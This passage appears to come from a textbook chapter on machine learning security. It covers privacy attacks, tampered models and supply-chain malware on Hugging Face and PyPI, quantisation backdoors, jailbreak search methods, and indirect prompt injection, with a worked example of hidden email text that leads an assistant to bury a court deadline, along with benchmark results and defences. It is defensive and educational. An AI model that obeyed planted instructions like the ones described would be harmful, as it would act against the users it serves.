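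Deduplicating the training data doesn't always reduce extraction. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 1.31 million different 50-token sequences from a Pythia model trained on deduplicated data, and 1.28 million from the ordinary version. This is probably because developers often remove only whole documents that closely match, so a licence or famous paragraph that appears on thousands of different pages remains. OpenAI had also removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data. Deduplication also doesn't remove a phone number that appears on only one page.

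### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training method A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of models that might result,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget in evasion, and δ is a tiny allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. When ε is close to zero, training produces almost the same distribution of results with or without a given person's record, so the model can reveal very little about whether that record was included.

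The definition also caps every membership test, including ones nobody has invented yet:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · (false positive rate) + δ.

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a membership inference attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the training examples. At the same false positive rate, the likelihood-ratio test identified 8.4% on CIFAR-10 models trained without differential privacy. The cap is the false positive rate multiplied by e^ε, which is about 2,981 when ε is 8. At that ε, the cap exceeds 100% for a false positive rate of 0.1% and so provides no useful limit, but for a rate of 0.001% it is still about 3%.

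The usual way to achieve this is to change the training step. The computer calculates a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, sums all the gradients, and adds random noise to the total before adjusting the parameters. No single example can then move the parameters far enough to stand out from the noise.

The noise also hides useful information that appears in only a few examples, such as the symptoms of a rare disease. Training takes longer as well. Carlini and colleagues gave these drawbacks as the reason leading language models of 2020, including GPT-3, didn't use differential privacy.

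In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) calls it the largest such model with published parameters. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of factual statements in its output that were correct. On scientific topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and 39.1% for GPT-2, from 2019. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%. Differential privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the training data of the older Gemma 2.

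The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each document is one record and a person's address appears in 50 documents, the effective ε for the address can be 50 times as large. Many developers save money by using differential privacy only in fine-tuning. A hospital that adapts a public model this way protects its patients, but not the people whose web pages the original developer collected.

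## Tampered models and software components

A hospital that adapts a public model has to trust the files it downloads. An attacker who has tampered with one of those files may get into the hospital's computers without altering its training data or querying its model.

### The parts of a deployed system

Few organisations train their own language model. Most download one from a public repository, usually Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models, and run it with free software written by others. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the parts of such a system that an attacker could tamper with as weights (the model's parameters), adapters, tokenizers, code and software dependencies. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, also list the step that shrinks a model to run on smaller computers.

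| Part | What it does | What an attacker could do by altering it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Determine the model's answers | Plant a hidden behaviour, or put code in the file that stores them |
| Adapter | Adds a few parameters to suit the model to one task | The same, in a much smaller file |
| Tokenizer files | Split text into tokens | Make the model read something other than what the user typed |
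| Chat template | Puts each message into the format the model expects | Add instructions to every prompt |
| Configuration and loading code | Build the model in the computer's memory | Run another program |
| Libraries | Run the model and connect it to other services | Steal passwords or change the model's answers |
| Updates | Replace any of the above | Make a part harmful after the operator has checked it |

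### Files that run code when someone loads them

Saving a model means writing objects in a computer's memory to a file. Pickle, Python's standard tool for this, writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. The computer follows these instructions when it loads the file, before the model is used. An instruction can call almost any function on the computer, including one that starts another program, so loading a pickle file carries risks similar to those of installing a program.

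Formats such as SafeTensors store only numbers and their labels, so the loading software has no instructions to follow. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, can instead save a model as a network of operations, some of which can read files or open network connections. Keras, a related library, lets developers include their own Python code in a model. It later added a safe mode that blocks such code, but Smith and Ingram warn that Keras still loaded files from older versions without blocking it.

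*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. Someone uploaded it to Hugging Face on 27 March 2026 as a version of Alibaba's Qwen. This weights file was only 10 kilobytes, while the real model would have needed about 300 megabytes. People downloaded it 108 times in three days without any of the platform's scanners flagging it. Hugging Face removed it within two days after Ali and Case reported it.

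A model repository can contain malware even if its weights file is safe. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the copy reproduced the original's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Hugging Face listed more than 200,000 downloads before removing the copy, although HiddenLayer warned in an earlier version of its report that the number might be inflated. The number of infected computers must be lower still, since the script did nothing until somebody ran it.

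### How common malicious models are

Published counts of suspect models on Hugging Face range from one in 18 to one in 650,000, mainly because they measure different things. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company Protect AI, which scans the platform, has found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Ali and Case ran each model in isolation with ModelShield, which records what the model does to the computer. Researchers at malspark looked for tampered chat templates and hidden programs in GGUF files, a format popular for running models on personal computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises malspark's findings.

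| Scan | Models examined | Result | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI, reported in May 2026 | over 4 million | 51,700 with unsafe or suspicious issues | 1.3% |
| Four scanners that don't run the model, tested by Ali and Case | 10,000 | 565 flagged by at least one scanner | 5.7% |
| The same 565, checked by hand | 10,000 | 8 malicious | 0.08% |
| ModelShield, uploads of March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 malicious | 0.04% |
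| ModelShield, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 malicious | 0.05% |
| malspark, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 malicious | 0.00015% |

Protect AI's "over 4 million" probably refers to scans, not models, because malspark found fewer than 3.3 million public repositories six months later. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) puts the company's total at 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories in April 2025. The share of flagged models may therefore be well above 1.3%. But a flag often means only that a file contains a function common in malware, and many harmless models contain the same functions.

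Many models labelled "malicious" are harmless experiments. Ali and Case classify only two of their 41 models as real malware. The others did things such as starting a program or opening a network connection, and many were probably tests. Similarly, in 2024 the security company JFrog called 10 of roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions "truly malicious", according to HITB (2024). Most of the rest looked like demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

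ModelShield detected only five of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000. If it missed the same share elsewhere, there were about 66 malicious models among the 105,000, rather than the 41 it detected. It found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other repositories.

Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database and found 3,757 (22.1%) named in the code of at least one open-source project. One, a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. This is good evidence that developers rely on unsafe file formats, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked those projects.

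### Weights that hide a behaviour

A file that contains only numbers can still hold a harmful model. A supplier can sell a model with a backdoor similar to those that attackers plant through training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived the customer's fine-tuning and even additional safety training.

Attackers can also exploit quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that it takes up less memory. Suppose the software rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so that 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker first trains a model that misbehaves after rounding. They then retrain it to behave well before rounding, but move each weight only within the range that keeps

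round(published weight) = round(malicious weight).

The published model behaves well when tested, but rounding its weights to lower precision restores the malicious behaviour. Whoever rounds them may be an innocent volunteer who wants to help others run the model at home.

Early versions of this attack worked only on simple rounding. *Mind the Gap* extended it to GGUF files, which use more complicated methods. The extended attack measures the difference between each original weight and its rounded version, and uses those differences to set how far the weights can move during training. It worked on three popular language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation.

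The scans in the table can't show how common such models are. They look for code, suspicious operations or planted instructions, and altered weights may involve none of these.

### Compromised packages

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two altered versions on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. These versions copied passwords, cloud-service keys and other credentials and sent them to the attacker's server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Developers and their automated systems normally download the package about 3 million times a day, so the altered versions were downloaded more than 40,000 times in that period, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM* (2026).

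PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and this exposed the token they needed to publish LiteLLM releases. Some agent software installs LiteLLM automatically, so the victims could include people who had never heard of it. People who had fixed their installation to an earlier version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle in which every component has a fixed version.

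Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, using stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve malicious releases on PyPI and Docker (Arghire, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). The altered version 1.107.0 stole credentials when Python started and could download further code, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026).

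In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, within 33 minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says the versions looked for credentials for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's build system. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that this was Microsoft's official package, not an imitation.

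### Whether this is ordinary software security

The malware in these packages stole credentials and did not need to interact with a model. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign that hit LiteLLM in March also compromised telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days later. The objection that this is ordinary software security is therefore correct for packages.

It is wrong about altered weights, where the harmful behaviour exists only because the model learned it. One can test other cases by asking whether the attack would still work if the file contained no trained model:

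| Case | Depends on a learned model? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM and Agent Framework | No | The malware stole credentials directly |
| Fake Privacy Filter | No | The model was only bait |
| Pickle file that runs code | No | The code runs with or without a model |
| Tampered chat template | Partly | The model has to follow the planted instructions |
| Altered weights | Yes | The behaviour is in the parameters |

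Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. They include supply-chain attacks only if these exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, as poisoned models do. But elsewhere they say model poisoning includes malicious code that a supplier adds to a model, so their scope could include the pickle files after all. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use a looser rule and include ordinary software flaws when a language model changes how the attack works or how much damage it does.

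Chat templates are the hardest to classify. malspark found five models with malicious templates, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a Windows program after the weights and used the template to instruct the model to begin every reply with a command. If the user pasted that command into a terminal, it would extract and start the program. The templates in the other three contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Loading the files doesn't trigger the attack, which works only if the model follows the instructions. It is therefore prompt injection through a model file, much like malicious tool descriptions that agents read.

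The number of AI attacks counted depends heavily on the rule for what qualifies. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported 3,501 Hugging Face pages promoting fake game cheats. A broad count for Hugging Face in 2026 could include those pages, ModelShield's 146 models and malspark's five, for a total of 3,652. A count limited to attacks that depend on a learned model would include only malspark's five.

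Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* that Hugging Face attributed an attack on the company to an AI agent. The broad count might also include this attack, but AI was the attacker's tool in that case. The narrow count is the right measure of how attacks on machine learning have grown, but a company deciding what to protect needs the broad count, because it loses its passwords in either kind of attack.

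Some attacks are both ordinary hacking and attacks on machine learning. Smith and Ingram argue that breaking into an AI system is often more practical than computing adversarial examples. An intruder could hack into a fraud detector and edit its parameters so that it makes the errors the intruder chose.

### Signing, scanning and provenance

A digital signature lets users check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since. It can expose an imitation like the fake Privacy Filter if the real developer signs its files and users check the signatures. It offers much less protection when attackers control the release process. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack, but in October attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases on Docker. A signature also doesn't show whether the signed weights contain a backdoor.

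Scanners that inspect files without running them have to trade missed attacks against false alarms. The four that Ali and Case tested caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had detected, a comparison that favors ModelShield because it caught all 41 by definition. On an independent collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, ModelShield caught only 47 of the malicious ones but raised no false alarms. The scanner ModelAudit caught 82 and wrongly flagged 91 harmless models. Most of the malicious models that ModelShield missed only did something harmless when run, such as printing a message.

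In the sample of 10,000, the scanners together raised about 70 false alarms for every malicious model, so users could easily start ignoring the warnings. Running each model reveals more and takes ModelShield a median of 12.3 seconds, but it can miss malware that waits for a particular input or date. Even a correct warning may not be enough. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described an adapter file that collected information about the user's computer and sent it out. Hugging Face had flagged the file as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

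Scanning only at upload misses later changes. The owner of two models that malspark found created their repositories with clean chat templates on 22 November, then added the malicious instructions four days later. Scanners can also miss new kinds of repository. In another November case, an AI agent published a model that contained malicious code but no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled the agent's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

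Provenance records show where a file came from and how it was made. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier PyPI releases with the public source code. The same check would have exposed the two malicious versions, because the attacker had uploaded them directly to PyPI without changing the source code. A large model's weights are harder to check this way, because reproducing them would mean training the model again. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its output can do.

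Few developers seem to make even the easy checks. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how 817 open-source projects used flagged models and found no sign of provenance checks in any recurring code pattern. Developers often bypassed the loading software's protections or relied on permissive default settings. Safer defaults would probably help these projects more than another optional check.

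## Jailbreaks and prompt injection: attacks written in ordinary language

The tampered chat templates on Hugging Face did harm only if a language model followed the instructions hidden in them. An attacker who can get instructions to a model another way, such as by typing them into a chat or sending an email, doesn't need to tamper with a file.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules, whereas in prompt injection a third party usually attacks the user, through text that the model reads. Many researchers call this third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection, and use "direct" prompt injection for a user typing instructions meant to override the developer's. Direct injection overlaps heavily with jailbreaking, and may also aim to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that somebody will eventually read those instructions,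 and to keep passwords and private data out of them.

A jailbroken chatbot produces only text. If the same model can run commands or send messages, the same jailbreak can lead to an action.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model writes anything, software joins the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents, web pages or tool results into one sequence of tokens. The model calculates its next token from the whole sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give priority to the instructions after certain markers. But models learn this priority from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

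*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Databases had the same problem when programmers built commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor could type part of a command, and the database would run it. The remedy was to send the command and the visitor's text separately.

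Nobody has found an equally clean remedy for language models, partly because users often want instructions and data mixed. For example, someone who tells an assistant to work through the to-do list in their notes is asking it to take instructions from a document.

### Jailbreaks

Alexander Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in safety training. First, training gives a model several aims, such as following instructions, continuing text fluently and refusing harmful requests, and attackers can use role-play or invented scenarios to set these against each other. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the rest of training, so a model may understand a rare language or a simple code quite well but have seen hardly any examples of refusals in it. Other jailbreaks rely on persuasion over a long conversation, in which the attacker starts with innocent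 questions and asks for a little more each time.

Software can also search for jailbreaks, much as it searches for adversarial images. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 0.007 but can't change a word by a tiny amount, so the search has to replace whole tokens. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues added a string of tokens s to a harmful request x and looked for the string that minimised

−ln P(agreeable opening | x + s),

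because a model that has begun its answer by agreeing will usually continue. They used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then tested the shortlist. Some strings computed on open models also worked on commercial ones. The strings looked like gibberish, which made them easy to filter. Later methods use another language model to rewrite the request in readable prose, check the reply and try again.

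Reported success rates depend heavily on how long the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat cites tests by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in conversations of several turns.

They also depend on what the judge counts as a success. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A judge who counts any answer to a forbidden question would call the genuine outputs successes, while one who counts only answers that would help somebody do harm would call them failures. The stricter standard makes more sense for estimating danger, but it also makes the developer look better, so it matters who applies it.

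### From an email to an unauthorised action

Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one test, they placed a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. It led a search assistant built on GPT-4 to search for a particular phrase, and that search brought up more instructions. In another test, they encoded the instructions so that a person couldn't read them, and the model decoded and followed them. A filter that looked for suspicious words would have missed both the short instruction, which could be quite bland, and the encoded ones.

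Suppose a lawyer has an AI assistant that can read her inbox and mark messages as read. Each morning she asks it to summarise anything urgent. An attacker who knows about one of her cases sends her an advertisement. Below the offer, in white text on a white background, the attacker has written that the court's message about Friday's deadline has been dealt with, and that any assistant reading the inbox should mark it as read and leave it out of the summary.

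When Ana asks her question, the assistant's software sends the model the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the question. The model responds with a call to the inbox tool. The software runs the tool and adds the text of a dozen new emails, including the advertisement, to the sequence. This step removes the white colouring, so the planted sentence looks like any other.

The model now continues a sequence that contains a real request from Ana and a sentence that resembles one. If it has been trained to favour the user strongly enough, it writes the summary and perhaps warns her about the advertisement. Otherwise it outputs a request to mark the court's email as read. The software confirms that this tool exists and that Ana has allowed the assistant to use it, then carries out the request. The model then writes a tidy summary that leaves out the deadline.

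The attacker never had Ana's password, and the assistant used only permissions she had given it. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because someone without authority has tricked it into misusing its own authority.

Ana's attacker had to know about the deadline, but many attacks need no such research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of hidden text with an instruction for an assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. An attacker could email this text to a thousand people and wait for their assistants to read it.

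### Databases, memories, tools and signs

A system that searches a database before answering usually converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, then retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A planted document must therefore be retrieved for the right question and then change the answer. In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues built such documents from two pieces of text, one that resembled the expected question and one that supported a false answer. Adding five of these documents per question to a database of millions produced the false answer about 90% of the time.

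An agent's saved notes are harder to trace. A sentence from a web page is easy to label as outside text when the agent first reads it, but once saved, it may come back in a later session looking like the agent's own record. Shen Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that if an agent shares one memory among all its users, an ordinary user can plant misleading records just by conversing with the agent.

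Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions, which often come from another company's server. The model may read a description at the start of a session even if it never uses the tool, while the user sees only the tool's name. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description told the agent to read private files and send their contents along with the numbers. A supplier can also change a description after the user has approved the tool.

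Greshake's team also put written instructions in a picture and showed it to LLaVA, an open model that reads images and text. They believed this was the first visual prompt injection. Unlike the panda attack, which altered pixels to exploit how a model recognises images, this attack affects the language part of the model, and the writing can be legible.

Physical signs can carry instructions in the same way. Luis Burbano and colleagues (2025) designed signs to redirect drones and driving systems, and tried them on a real robotic car. A vehicle can't ignore all text in front of its camera, because it has to read road signs.

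### Tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025 CAISI published a test of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent comes across planted instructions while performing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated environments they weren't designed for.

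The low figure measured the model's resistance to old attacks, which a real attacker has no reason to use. CAISI also added more dangerous goals, such as downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, and frequently got the agent to pursue them.

Repeating an attack helped too. Across five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

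1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which for p = 57% and k = 25 is practically 100%. The measured 80% suggests that some attacks almost never work in a given situation, however often the attacker repeats them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, which resembled Ana's, an attacker used a marketing email to hide a deadline. Participants usually had to trigger a harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

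The most successful strategy, planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts. This makes sense if the model processes its earlier reasoning as part of the same sequence as all other text. Another participant's template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks on strong models transferred well to weaker ones. A sample of 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5.

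Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would usually know less. But the average also includes every failed idea and every beginner's attempt, so a skilled attacker with time could do much better. Published rates for Opus 4.5, including those in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how far the choice of measure can move the result:

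| What the figure measures | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| 2,679 attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% |
| One "very strong" attack in a Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% |
| Ten attempts in that benchmark | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% |
| 100 attempts in that benchmark | 63% |

(Gray Swan is the security company that ran the competition.)

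Success rates also depend on how success is defined. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted as successes, because the final reply also had to meet other conditions, such as concealment. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many kinds of planted text, reports a success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the results and 15.4% when fixed rules check them.

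Some of an attack's apparent successes would have happened without it. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes tests without planted text, and in a task about reviewing papers, one model did what the attacker wanted in 3% of them. Each of six simple attacks raised that rate to 100%, so the baseline made little difference, but a 3% baseline would account for most of a measured success rate of 4%.

### The 2026 models

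Anthropic's September 2026 card includes a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks chosen because they transferred well between models. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. It was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Such scores go out of date quickly. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. The later version has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

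Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains on earlier Claude models and then runs against newer ones. In the coding test, Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reported results for an older version of Shade and for a newer one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. It also tested the newer version with a filter that checks tool results for planted instructions:

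| Model, with extended reasoning | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with filter | Scenarios with at least one success, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Better training of the attacker raised its success rate against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9% on the same scenarios. CAISI found a similar effect in January 2025 with a much older model. The test is harsher than most real attacks because Shade had been trained on those scenarios and could fail hundreds of times without having its account closed. Still, these results suggest that the benchmark's 1.0% does not describe how safe Fable 5.1 is against a determined attacker.

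Another safeguard accounts for much of Fable 5.1's rate. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test. Every successful attack was against the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This shows that a safeguard against misuse by the customer can expose the same customer to an attack by somebody else. It doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted requests, since they may have included the most dangerous ones.

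When Fable 5.1 worked as an agent through a graphical interface, Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts. But the graphical interface was the model's weakest area in the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

This test is a risky way to compare different companies' models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used Shade on another model, warns that Shade was trained against Claude. A model from a different family might resist the attacks only because they were written for Claude.

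*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in documents that language models use to prepare compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. On Sonnet 5, attempts to override the task succeeded 0% of the time and attempts to extract data 2%, so some other kind of attack must have succeeded more often than the 10.7% average.

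Newer and larger models aren't reliably safer. In *INFUSE*, the language-model judge counted attacks as successful in 26.3% of GPT-5's runs, 12.6% of GPT-5.4's and 8.4% of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano's. The small model may simply have been worse at carrying out the attacker's task. In the competition, models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with how often attacks on them succeeded, and the correlation was not statistically significant. How developers train a model seems to matter more than how capable it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites earlier CAISI tests in which DeepSeek's models were easier than leading American ones to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away passwords.

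### Training models to resist

The most direct defence is to train a model on examples of prompt injection and reward it for continuing with the user's task. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which the attacker improves by competing with models that are learning to resist it. OpenAI then used the attacker to make its models more robust. Adversarial training for image classifiers follows the same idea, with PGD as the attacker instead of a language model.

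It also has the same weakness, in that the model learns to resist the attacks it was trained against. Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was in the competition's less robust group of open models. It may have started from a weaker base than its commercial rivals, so the result doesn't show that the training failed, but the training didn't make it as robust as they were.

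*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) tries to restore the separation between instructions and data that databases have. Its format puts outside text in blocks marked as data, and training teaches the model to read those blocks without following any instructions in them. This gives the model a much more consistent signal than ordinary chat formatting does. However, the separation is still learned behavior, and a model that applied it very strictly would be inconvenient for someone who wants an assistant to follow a to-do list in outside text.

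Developers who can't retrain a model can mark outside text and tell the model, in its prompt, not to follow instructions there. This costs almost nothing and doesn't achieve much either. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested one such method, Spotlight, against attacks that tamper with the task an agent is performing. The figures below show how often the attacks succeeded, and how often the agents completed their tasks when nobody was attacking:

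| Model | Attack success without Spotlight | With Spotlight | Tasks completed without Spotlight | With Spotlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 98.9% | 100.0% |

Spotlight did not harm ordinary work, and its extra instructions may have helped slightly, but it reduced attacks by at most three percentage points. Agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks under attack. Without Spotlight, Sonnet 4's completion rate fell from 97.8% to 81.7%.

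### Filtering what comes in

A filter checks outside text before the agent acts on it. Anthropic's filter reduced the newer Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, a large improvement against an attacker with only one or two attempts. With 200 attempts, however, Shade still succeeded at least once in just as many scenarios. For Sonnet 5, whose training already stopped most attacks, the filter lowered the success rate by only another four percentage points.

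Filtering is difficult because ordinary text is full of instructions. "Please confirm by Friday" may be a routine request from a colleague or part of an attack by a stranger. A filter strict enough to catch attacks written in the style of office correspondence would also interrupt legitimate work. Planted documents that support a false answer are even harder to filter, because the filter would have to detect that the answer is false. Filters with low attack success rates also need testing against attackers who know about them, because such attackers defeated most of the twelve defences in a 2025 test.

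### Limiting what an agent may do

Other defences assume that the model will sometimes follow planted text and try to limit the damage. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines its input filter with a classifier that checks each action before the agent takes it. In a test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, it reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 to none. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The attacks had also worked on an older model, and there is no sign that anyone adapted them to the classifier.

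Asking a person to approve every important action is simpler. It would have protected Ana if she had read the request to mark the court's email as read. But people who approve dozens of routine actions a day soon stop reading the requests, and an assistant that asks about everything saves little time.

In October 2025 Meta proposed that an agent should work without human approval only if it has at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside world. Ana's assistant has all three, so under this rule she would have to approve its actions or limit it to summarising. Either would reduce the risk, though a summary could still leave out the deadline.

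CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the software around the model to separate instructions from untrusted data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. Another model reads untrusted data, such as emails, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break its security rules, such as sending a private file to an address found in an untrusted email.

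For Ana's request, the program would fetch the new emails, use the reading model to identify the urgent ones, and show her the result. It has no step for marking an email as read, so the planted sentence can't cause that action. The sentence could still cause the reading model to label the deadline as not urgent, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than the accuracy of a summary.

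On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. Seven percentage points is a modest loss for a bank's assistant, but some tasks suffer more than others. The hardest are those in which the right action depends on instructions in the outside text, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing them. For example, an assistant built this way can safely summarise a to-do list but will struggle to carry out the tasks on it.

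## Why defences have not kept up

CaMeL limits what an agent can do even when planted text fools one of its models. Most other defences try to make the model itself harder to fool. Many seemed very effective when published, but nearly all those that other researchers re-tested proved much weaker.

The inventors of defences had often tested them with attacks designed for undefended models. A fairer test uses an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker may use any method within the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including any perturbation budget.

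### How a defence can hide the gradient

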